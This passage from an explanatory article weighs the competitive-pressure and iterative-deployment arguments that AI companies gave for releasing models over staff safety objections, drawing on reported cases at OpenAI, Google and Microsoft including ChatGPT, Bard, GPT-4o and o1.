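# Competitive pressure and iterative deployment as reasons for releasing AI over staff objections

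## What are the two reasons, and where did they come from?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic build large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to answer questions, write prose and produce code. For each system, the company has to make a release decision about whether to make it available to the public, when and on what terms. Sometimes employees raise a staff objection, a warning before release that the system is unsafe or that the company has tested it too little. Executives who go ahead anyway tend to give one of two reasons. One is the competitive-pressure argument that rivals will release their own systems regardless, so delay is pointless or too damaging. The other is iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems to real users so that the company learns from each how to make the next one safer.

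OpenAI made most of the case for iterative deployment publicly between 2022 and 2025. Readers have to piece together the competitive-pressure argument, mostly from remarks to reporters and internal messages.

### How companies decide to release

The sequence is roughly the same across companies. It starts with pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a system's safety before it reaches users. This includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. OpenAI finished training its GPT-4 model in August 2022 and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, continued to evaluate, attack and revise it after that. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says this work lasted more than six months.

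Next, in internal review, specialists write up the risks and pass their assessment to managers or a committee. A New York Times report of April 2023, available in full as Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, describes parts of this process at two companies. Google had a Responsible Innovation group that wrote risk evaluations, and an Advanced Technology Review Council that included research and safety executives. Microsoft had an Office of Responsible AI that developed company policy, but five current and former employees told the Times that the company did not consistently enforce or follow that policy. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, said six years of work on AI ethics had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

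One or more executives give final approval for the launch. Written rules may bind them to some degree. OpenAI, for example, sets deployment criteria in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards.

Staff can object at any of these points. A red-teamer may report a failure that nobody has fixed, or complain that the schedule leaves too little time to look for failures. A reviewer may recommend against launch. Reviewers usually advise and executives decide, so at sign-off the objection is one consideration among several, and an executive who overrules it needs a competing reason to release.

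Some staff want their companies to move faster, though. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried a report, based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees, about pressure to speed up after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. At Meta, some of that pressure came from employees, who had circulated memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster.

An executive who partly believes an objection can usually limit the release instead of shelving the product. OpenAI first released GPT-3 and InstructGPT as private betas. In 2026, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners in a limited preview. At the time, the US government wanted to review new models before their public release.

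### The competitive-pressure argument

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rivals will release a comparable system soon, whatever this company does.
2. Delay is costly, because users, revenue and influence go to whoever ships first.
3. Waiting would not make the world safer, because people would simply use a rival's system.

Conclusion: the company should release now, in spite of the objection.

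The argument from competitive pressure is only a business case unless it includes the claim that waiting would not make the world safer. A product can be both commercially urgent and dangerous, so an employee who warns of danger has not denied the urgency. The claim about waiting does address the warning, but it is demanding, because a rival would have to fill the gap quickly with something at least as risky.

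In a more ambitious version of the argument, the company is more careful than its competitors, so everyone is safer if it stays in front. According to an account of the industry's origins in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), the founders of the leading AI companies held a similar view. They were among the people most worried about AI, and they justified building it by their belief that only they could keep it from endangering the planet.

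In public, executives have talked more often about the race than about what waiting would achieve. Semafor's *Microsoft has the edge in AI race with the help of ChatGPT* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, telling journalists "The race starts today" at the February 2023 launch of a Bing search engine with an AI chatbot. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected that description the same year. PYMNTS's *Google Says AI ‘Not a Race’ as Microsoft Launches Upgrades* quotes a passage in which he complained of attempts to "reduce this moment to just a competitive AI race" and wrote that the race to build AI responsibly mattered more. Neither man was answering a particular staff objection. Nadella's line was launch-day rhetoric and doesn't prove that he had considered waiting and decided against it.

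How much delay the argument rules out depends on how close the rivals are and how much it matters to be first. If a few weeks decide who owns the market, even two more weeks of red teaming could lose the company that market. If customers switch easily, or the nearest competitor is six months behind, someone could accept all three premises and still agree to the two-week delay.

### The argument for iterative deployment

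This one has more moving parts.

1. Testing before release misses failures and misuse that real use reveals.
2. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and it adapts by living with actual systems.
3. A series of small steps is safer than one large jump in capability.

Conclusion: the company should release successive systems early, while mistakes are still cheap, and carry the lessons forward.

The claim about testing grew out of OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, which it opened to outside developers and researchers in June 2020. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had built its guidelines and detection systems around the abuses it expected, such as misleading political content and malware, but then caught people using the model to send spam promoting dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of generated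 text because earlier influence operations had involved long misleading articles, but a pilot study suggested that the caps had little effect on policy violations.

These surprises were fairly modest, and OpenAI found them through a careful process. In 2022, it said its method was to analyse risks and red-team first, start with a small user base, pilot unusual applications with a few customers, limit how much each customer could use, and review incidents afterwards. It wanted to learn what it could at small scale before any larger launch.

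OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave the more ambitious rationale in 2023. The company described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". It wanted to deploy weaker versions along the way to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which society's first encounter with a very powerful system would also be its only chance to handle it well. The company argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to see what was happening and to regulate AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The blogger Scott Alexander restated the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, writing that people prepare better for both technical and political problems when things happen gradually and they have concrete AIs to think about.

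Altman put the adaptation point more personally in a 2023 profile in The Atlantic, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*. He said OpenAI could have kept building "in our building here for five more years" and produced something jaw-dropping, but the public would have had no chance to prepare for the shock. In the same profile, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of GPT-4 that "every day it's sitting idle is a day lost for humanity". His concern was the benefits people miss while a model goes unreleased, which is a reason to avoid delay that doesn't depend on competition or on learning from deployment.

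The preference for small steps rests on a more technical idea. According to a copy of the 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, titled *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines (AGI arrives soon) with a slow takeoff (things move gradually after that). Part of their reasoning was that an early start leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that developers could suddenly apply to a new method, producing a leap. This is a case for building early rather than for release, since a company that trained ever larger models without releasing them would use the available computing power just as fast. Releasing the models also lets outsiders watch the steps.

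One of OpenAI's conditions on iterative deployment bears directly on the competitive-pressure argument. In the 2023 post, OpenAI promised to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the downsides outweighed the upsides, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides. The 2022 post had quoted the company's 2018 Charter on the danger of a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions. In April 2023 OpenAI added that future systems might need longer than GPT-4's six months, and called for global governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". *Built for broad benefit*, a later OpenAI statement, looked to an organisation that would help the world coordinate, including by slowing frontier development when needed, which leaves open what one company should do alone. The founding statements of iterative deployment therefore present the race as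 a hazard and possibly a ground for slowing down, so an executive who gives both reasons for the same launch is justifying release with something OpenAI had listed as a reason to reconsider it.

By 2025 the tone had changed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted two views of how AGI will arrive. If it arrives suddenly, developers should treat today's systems more cautiously than they seem to deserve, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2 in 2019. If it is one point in a continuous progression, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI took the second view and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

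That sentence is stronger than anything in the 2022 post, which described deployment as a source of risk that the company managed and learned from. The rest of the 2025 statement is more guarded. OpenAI allowed that a model's risks might one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. It might then limit access to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. It also conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which matters because much of the argument depends on lessons carrying over. The company has stayed optimistic about society's ability to adapt. Its *AI progress and recommendations* expresses a long-held feeling that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". That is a hope about the future, and the history behind it could also support gloomier readings.

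The argument for iterative deployment favours releasing in steps over hiding everything until the end, but it doesn't determine when each step should happen. An employee can accept every premise and still ask for three more weeks of testing or a smaller first group of users. To answer that employee, the executive must also argue that whatever goes wrong will be mild enough for the company to notice and fix in time. That claim is about a particular system, and the employee usually disputes it.

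### Three grades of evidence

Companies rarely explain a contested launch in any detail, and most of the known cases became public through leaks, lawsuits and departing staff. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) covered a group of current and former employees who wanted more transparency from the industry and protection for whistle-blowers.

Evidence about why an executive released something comes in three grades. A reason is *stated* if the executive gave it openly, in an interview, a speech or a company post; *documented* if an internal record, such as an email or a recording, shows it; and *attributed* if staff, plaintiffs or journalists report or infer it. The grades reflect how directly the evidence connects a reason to the person who decided, which is only loosely related to whether it was the real reason. A stated reason may be public relations,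 and a documented one is often a few phrases that a reporter chose from a longer text, while an attributed one can rest on a lot of careful interviewing.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI gave one reason for launching ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and others have attributed a second to it. The stated reason was iterative deployment, which had its own heading in the launch post. OpenAI (2022) called the release a "research preview" meant to gather users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, and it ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. It said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, an earlier code-writing model, had informed ChatGPT's safeguards. It also admitted that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and would sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

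The attributed reason is competition. A year after ChatGPT's launch, the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours of a rival's chatbot had hurried it. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, they interviewed ten current and former employees for the article. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Willison (2023), many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise the launch had happened. Some of those who knew bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the total passed a million in five days.

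The two reasons are compatible, since a company can want feedback and also want it before a competitor gets it. It is easy to read too much into the detail about safety staff, because it concerns people outside the project. OpenAI's launch post thanks Jan Leike and Sandhini Agarwal, both co-authors of the 2022 post on safety lessons, so at least some people with that background contributed to the work. The betting pool seems more telling. OpenAI's method in 2022 was to start with a small user base, and whatever it had learned that way had come mostly from other products. Here it opened a free service to the public, and even the highest guess in the pool was too low by a factor of ten.

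### The Microsoft email

ChatGPT's success put pressure on the rest of the industry, and the clearest record of it is an email by Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft. The Times viewed the email and quoted from it in the April 2023 report that Communications Today reprinted. Schillace wrote that worrying about "things that can be fixed later" was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment". He added that when the industry shifts to a new kind of technology, the company that introduces a product first "is the long-term winner just because they got started first", and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

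People often quote the "fixed later" sentence as a statement of both reasons, and that is about right. The urgency of "in this moment" is competitive, as the lines about winners and weeks make plain, and "fixed later" repeats part of the argument for iteration. OpenAI argued that a company has to release a system to discover certain faults. Schillace, however, was writing about faults that people were already worrying about, and a company learns nothing new about whether those exist by releasing the system. His sentence also covers only things that *can* be fixed later, and leaves open who decides which those are. Engineers can patch a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but they cannot call back disinformation that has already spread, which was one of the harms that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had described in internal documents in 2022.

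Schillace sent the email in March 2023, a month after Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot, so it cannot have been the reason for that release. The Times also did not present it as a reply to the employees' warnings. The email is good evidence of how one senior executive thought about speed and fixing problems while Microsoft was shipping new AI products every week, but it is weak evidence about any single release decision.

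The two reasons still appeared together in May 2025, when Jay Parikh, who leads Microsoft's core AI work, said "It's all about speed" in an interview for Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (2025) and described the goal as learning "faster than any of the other folks out there". In 2022 OpenAI had presented learning from use as a way to make systems safer, but Parikh saw it as a way to beat Google.

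## What happened at Google before the Bard launch?

Google had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it did not let the public use them. In 2020 it announced one called Meena and then held it back as too risky, according to three people interviewed for the New York Times report that Communications Today reprinted. A later language model, LaMDA, drew attention in 2022 when a Google engineer described it as sentient.

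Executives defended this caution at a company-wide meeting in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, when employees asked whether Google was losing its edge to less careful startups. According to Gizmodo's summary, they answered that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the company faced much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Newsio (2022), which reposted CNBC's report of the meeting. He also said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out".

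Ten months later, Google gave a more public-spirited explanation for holding back when the US Department of Justice took it to court for illegally dominating online search. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that it had seemed "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users, because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports both his testimony and the government's theory that Google held back for fear of losing its search monopoly and hurried only when Microsoft became a threat.

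Google could have had more than one of these motives. Dean's remark is probably the best evidence, since he made it before the launch and it doesn't flatter Google much. Raghavan was speaking for Google as a defendant, which needed an innocent explanation for the delay, while the government's lawyers needed one that showed wrongdoing. Still, by Google's own account, a chatbot's factual errors had been reason enough to keep it from the public. Employees complained of the same problem in early 2023, when Google was preparing to launch Bard.

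### The "code red"

The most detailed account of those months is Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which Insurance Journal (2023) reprinted. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents. According to the employees, senior leaders declared a competitive "code red" in December 2022 and became willing to take more risk. The leaders also decided that the public might forgive new products' faults if Google called the products "experiments".

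Sundar Pichai has denied declaring the code red. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* attributed it to someone else in management, who told employees to shift time and resources to AI projects. Search Engine Journal quoted Pichai as conceding that people had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red", and reported that he was encouraging teams to move urgently. The disagreement is about who used the phrase, and nobody seems to dispute that Google sped up.

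That December, Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, told her staff that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Gennai said child safety would still need a full score, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Her reason for lowering the pass mark was that Google might not have time to wait. That reason is more notable than the lower mark itself, since nobody knows how to build a language model without bias. Bloomberg did not report any finding that 80 percent was safe enough.

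The Times also reviewed a recording of Gennai describing a meeting of Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had told the executives there that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. In Gennai's retelling, Walker called this "the company priority", asked for their concerns and added "Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards. The recording is evidence of pressure from the top, although it relies on Gennai's memory of what Walker said, and the words the Times quoted don't mention a rival. The evidence for competition as a motive is the timing, just after ChatGPT's release, and what the employees told Bloomberg.

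### The February announcement

On 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Bard as an "experimental conversational A.I. service" built on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). At first only selected testers could use it. Microsoft presented its new Bing the following day.

Google has denied that the two dates were connected. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president in charge of search, testified that one could not conclude Google had rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* is scornful of this but gives a useful timeline. On 2 February, Microsoft invited one of the site's journalists to its event on the 7th, and Google announced Bard less than 24 hours before the event. Pichai had given staff a different explanation in March. He said that news of Bard could leak once Google decided to bring in outside testers, so the company wanted to present it in its own way first. Elias (2023),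 in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, reported the remark from an audio recording. A fear of leaks explains why Google would announce a product it hadn't launched, but not why it chose that Monday.

In a short promotional video, a user asked Bard which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard's answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on Wednesday 8 February, shortly before Google presented more of its AI work at an event in Paris. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day. Fortune (2023) reported a share price of around $99 in midday trading, down from $108 at the previous close.

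In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger blamed Alphabet's $100 billion loss in market value on both Bard's wrong answer and the Paris event, which had failed to impress and did not explain how or when Google would build Bard into search. Investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft. An executive could therefore have read the loss as a warning against careless releases or as a reason to release faster.

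Google replied that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", and said it was starting one that week with its outside testers. So Google had published Bard's answer in an advertisement before the outside testing had properly begun.

### Wrong answers and dangerous answers

Pichai also asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard before launch, according to VKTR, and company leaders asked them to rewrite its wrong answers. Many of their objections were about quality. One employee called Bard "cringe-worthy", another called it "a pathological liar", and in February a third wrote in an internal message group that it was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed that message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Nobody has reported how many of them wanted Google to call off the launch.

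Some testers warned about physical harm. One employee wrote that Bard, when asked how to land a plane, regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". Bloomberg cited screenshots of the internal discussion, so there is documentary evidence that employees criticised Bard before the launch. It is harder to judge how bad the advice was, because Bloomberg did not reproduce Bard's answers. A holiday diver might well ask a chatbot about diving, but hardly anyone will land a plane with a chatbot's help, and a tester who asks about that is deliberately trying to get bad answers.

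Both kinds of objection arise because Bard could produce false statements that sounded right. They need different replies because Google can correct a wrong answer about a telescope later, but a correction can't help a diver who has already followed bad advice. Gennai's group had also recorded concerns about chatbots beyond factual errors, including users becoming emotionally attached to them and people using them for mass harassment online.

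At a company-wide meeting on 2 March, employees were as worried about strategy and embarrassment as about safety. Staff had called the February presentation "rushed" and "botched", and one comment at the meeting described the AI launch as a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed with the premise and said Google had been working deeply on AI for a long time. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, insisted that "Bard is not search" and presented it as a creative companion. That would have partly answered the complaints about accuracy, since made-up information matters less in a brainstorming tool, but Krawczyk immediately added that Google couldn't stop people from using Bard like search.

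### The risk evaluation

In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the launch, two people familiar with the process told The Times. Bloomberg's sources also said the evaluation had found Bard unready because it could cause harm.

Bloomberg reported that Gennai then overruled the evaluation, while the Times reported that she changed the document itself, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputed both accounts. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not solely hers, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward". She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks.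 She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed.

In all the accounts, Gennai altered the evaluation before Google's leaders acted on it. The accounts differ on whether her changes made the risks look smaller or larger, and outsiders can't tell which is right because neither newspaper published the document. The claim that she removed the recommendation is better supported. It comes from anonymous sources, but it fits well with her own explanation that reviewers should not have made one. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* later reported a similar story from an anonymous former employee, who said the experts had called the model unsafe and Gennai had edited their responses. This person may have been one of the earlier sources, so the story adds little independent support.

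Gennai's point that senior leaders made the decision matters for deciding who was responsible, but it doesn't address the Times's charge. If she deleted the recommendation first, the leaders may have approved the launch without knowing that two of the company's reviewers had advised against it. A company can reasonably have some people assess risks and others decide, but it is harder to defend leaving the decision-makers unaware that the assessors thought the product should wait. Neither report establishes what the leaders knew from other conversations.

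Calling Bard an "experiment" lowered the public's expectations. According to Gennai, it was also the reason reviewers could not recommend against the launch. This was odd, because calling a release an experiment normally suggests that someone should be ready to stop it.

### The launch

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, with a waiting list for people in the United States and Britain. Pichai told a New York Times podcast, as reported by The Decoder, that Google had used a "lightweight and efficient version" of LaMDA. He said Google wanted to proceed cautiously, find out what people asked, and improve the system from there. The Decoder noted that smaller models are also cheaper to run. By May 2026, Bard's successor, Gemini, had 900 million regular users by Google's own count, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

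Gennai told Bloomberg that the senior leaders approved a limited launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In its overview of Bard, Google says it used technical filters on responses, ranked the remaining ones by quality, and had human reviewers examine flagged responses. Google told the Times that it had limited the release because of the internal debates about the risks. If so, the objections changed the terms of the release but didn't stop it. In its replies to the two newspapers, Google didn't say whether anyone had retested the questions about planes and diving.

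Pichai's launch-day memo to staff, which Business Today's *'Things can go wrong'* (2023) printed in full, did not mention competitors. He thanked the 80,000 employees who had helped test Bard and mentioned another 10,000 "trusted testers". He wrote that as more people used Bard, they would surprise the company and "things will go wrong", but that their feedback was "critical to improving the product and the underlying technology".

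### Which reason did Google give?

Google's stated reason was iterative deployment. Pichai put it plainly in his memo, and he had already told staff at the March meeting that products like Bard get better as more people use them, which he called a "virtuous cycle". Bloomberg reported that some employees agreed and wanted the public to have new technology as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster.

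Google's practice also matched the argument for iterative deployment better than OpenAI's had with ChatGPT. Google invited users gradually, in two countries, and gave them a model that Pichai admitted was not its strongest. From these users, Google could learn things its employees could not tell it, such as how often people ask a chatbot for diving advice. But testers had already found that Bard's diving advice was bad, so the useful question was whether Google could fix those answers, or make Bard refuse to give them, before launch. Pichai's memo was also about improving the product, a looser aim than making the next system safer.

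The competitive-pressure argument comes mostly from others rather than from Google itself. The 18 workers who spoke to Bloomberg described a race to keep up, and the Justice Department argued much the same in court. The recording of Gennai gives this some documentary support. Together with the speed of the change after ChatGPT, this is strong evidence that competition affected the timing, although Google denied that it did so for the February announcement.

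No Google executive in these accounts answered the safety objection by arguing that holding Bard back would not have protected anyone. They could have made a decent case for this, because ChatGPT had been available for nearly four months and Microsoft's chatbot for six weeks, so people could already get doubtful advice from a chatbot. Some Google employees also believed that Bard was safer than its rivals. An early Associated Press test, published by Fortune (2023), slightly supported this belief. The reporter found Bard tamer than Bing and saw none of the disturbing behaviour that other journalists had met. But one conversation doesn't establish how either system handled dangerous questions. Dean's worry in December also weakens the case for release, because people who are used to trusting Google for facts may be more inclined to believe its wrong answers.

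The best-documented failure of Bard's early months is the telescope error, which embarrassed Google but hurt no user. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, files Bloomberg's investigation under its entry for that error. Neither Bloomberg nor the Times described anyone injured by Bard, but both published within about a month of the launch, when Google was still limiting access. That was too early to tell whether the reviewers had been too cautious, and someone who followed bad diving advice might never have reported where it came from.

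## What happened at OpenAI before the GPT-4o release?

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound together, on 13 May 2024. Almost five months earlier, it had published the standard its models had to meet before release, whereas Google's standards for Bard were internal and a manager could lower them. OpenAI staff and executives later disagreed over whether the company had tested GPT-4o properly against its published standard, and whether a Google event had limited the time for testing.

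### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) deals with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Under it, staff score each model in four categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion
- autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help

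Staff score the model as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI promised to deploy only models that score medium or below with safeguards in place.

Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model is a medium persuasion risk if it is about as convincing as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. It is a high risk if it matches a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI explained as something that could dramatically affect elections. The company admitted that these thresholds were speculative.

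Under the framework, a Preparedness team would run the tests, and a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company would review the results and make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designated, would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI added that its leaders could decide without the advisory group, which had no power to "filibuster".

The framework doesn't specify how long testing should last. OpenAI committed to testing as often as needed to catch any significant change in a model's abilities, and to including versions specially trained for misuse, to get close to the worst case. It also planned yearly safety drills, partly to test its procedures against "the pressures of our business or our culture". But the rule about scores works less well for a model the company has barely examined than for one it already knows to be dangerous, because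 hurried testers are less likely to find whatever would have led to a "high" score.

### The week of testing

GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the framework, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three people complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said "We basically failed at the process."

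The Post also interviewed a representative of the Preparedness team, who spoke anonymously and gave the other side. He said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". He had expected this, and in April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

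A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. The representative said top executives had fully supported the team and he didn't think it had skimped on the tests. He also said this was not the best way to do it, that the team was rethinking its whole approach, and that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

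OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

Both sides agree that OpenAI set the launch date first and had to fit the tests in before it, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. The launch party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had a fallback version ready and could have launched something that day whatever the tests found. But the fallback plan could work only if the results arrived before the launch and the advisory group had time to understand them.

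Many of the employees who objected expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, so they were objecting to the testing rather than warning that the model was dangerous. Bard's testers, by contrast, had already seen it give dangerous advice. Expecting a pass was reasonable, because GPT-4o was roughly as good as OpenAI's existing GPT-4 Turbo at English text and code. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week* suggested that OpenAI rushed either because it was reckless or because its leaders thought the risks of current AI were exaggerated. The second explanation fits what the staff expected, but it doesn't answer their complaint, because a company that rushes its tests when it expects a pass may do the same with a model that could fail.

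The week that the Post described was for testing catastrophic risk, but some coverage, such as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline* (2024), treated it as all of the safety testing. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report published on 8 August, OpenAI wrote that it had run catastrophic-risk evaluations throughout the model's development, with "a final sweep" before launch, and that more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked on successive versions from early March to late June. The outside red teaming therefore ran for about ten weeks before the launch and about six weeks after it, when it focused on voice features that OpenAI had not yet released. GPT-4o seems to have been tested for less time than GPT-4, which had six months, although the two periods are not strictly comparable.

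### "Shiny products"

Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 post on safety lessons, resigned days after the launch. He had helped lead the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than today's. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike was describing a trend, since his sentence begins "over the past years" in the Washington Examiner's fuller quotation, and he didn't lead the team that ran the GPT-4o tests. The Post also quoted William Saunders, a former research engineer, who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had resigned in February, before GPT-4o's tests were compressed. Both remarks make the complaints about GPT-4o more believable because they suggest that the problem was not new, but neither is evidence about what happened that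 spring.

### Who chose 13 May, and why?

The Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, but not why they chose it. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2024) noted that it came one day before Google's I/O developer conference, where Google was expected to present its own AI news.

In late September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported employees' complaints about rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to Slashdot's summary, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024). A few days later, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline through its own sources and linked the launch date to Google. One source said the safety teams had only nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed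 earlier models when safety teams asked, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

According to these sources, OpenAI knew that Google would tease a model with similar abilities at its conference. OpenAI scheduled its own event for the day before to draw attention away from Google's announcements and stop people from concluding that Google was pulling ahead.

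Kahn and colleagues also reported that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing when it launched GPT-4o, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release. The Preparedness representative had told the Post that the tests were complete. Both accounts could be true if the team had run every test but not yet checked all the results. If so, OpenAI met the framework's written rule with a score that was still provisional.

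OpenAI denied the competitive motive. It told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release timelines, and that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o. Its public defence was therefore that it had done the testing properly, rather than that competition justified doing less.

Anonymous sources said that Google's event determined the date of OpenAI's. Their account is believable because I/O was on the public calendar and OpenAI held its event one day earlier. But it is less well documented than the pressure on Google's reviewers, which a recording partly captured. An internal message about the choice of date would make the account more convincing, but no one has produced one.

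Even if the sources are right, the motive they describe falls well short of the full competitive-pressure argument. None of them said an OpenAI executive had claimed that waiting would be pointless because Google would release an equally risky model anyway. OpenAI stood to lose mostly publicity from a two-week delay. Publicity mattered to a company that was losing billions of dollars a year and needed investors to see it as the leader, but two weeks of headlines is a small gain to weigh against a request for more safety testing. An executive could have made a better case by pointing out that people already had access to a comparable model, GPT-4 Turbo, so holding back GPT-4o would have protected them from very little.

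The argument for iterative deployment hardly came up either. Holding back the voice features was a form of staged release, and it probably helped, since red-teamers kept testing them for weeks after the text version came out. Fortune also quoted OpenAI as saying that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely, which gave the company "confidence in its risk assessment". OpenAI learned this from deployment, but months after the decision in May, so it could not have been a reason for that decision.

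### The same complaint in September

OpenAI had promised more time after GPT-4o. Four months later, on 12 September 2024, it released o1, a model built to work through problems in logic and mathematics, and similar complaints followed. According to Kahn and colleagues, many staff thought o1 was not ready, and some thought it was not safe enough. Their source said that Altman had insisted on a quick release largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. OpenAI was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion.

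The source said that many of Murati's teams had objected and were overruled. The team that makes a model's answers safer and more helpful would normally finish before a launch, but it was still working on o1 weeks after its release. OpenAI had released only a less capable "preview" and a "mini" version for mathematics and coding, so some of that work may have been for later versions.

OpenAI replied with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" at every step and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. In what Fortune quoted, they did not explain why Altman had wanted to release o1 so quickly. Only one anonymous source described Altman's reasons, so that account is weaker than the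 account of the GPT-4o date, which had several sources.

### Did GPT-4o really pass?

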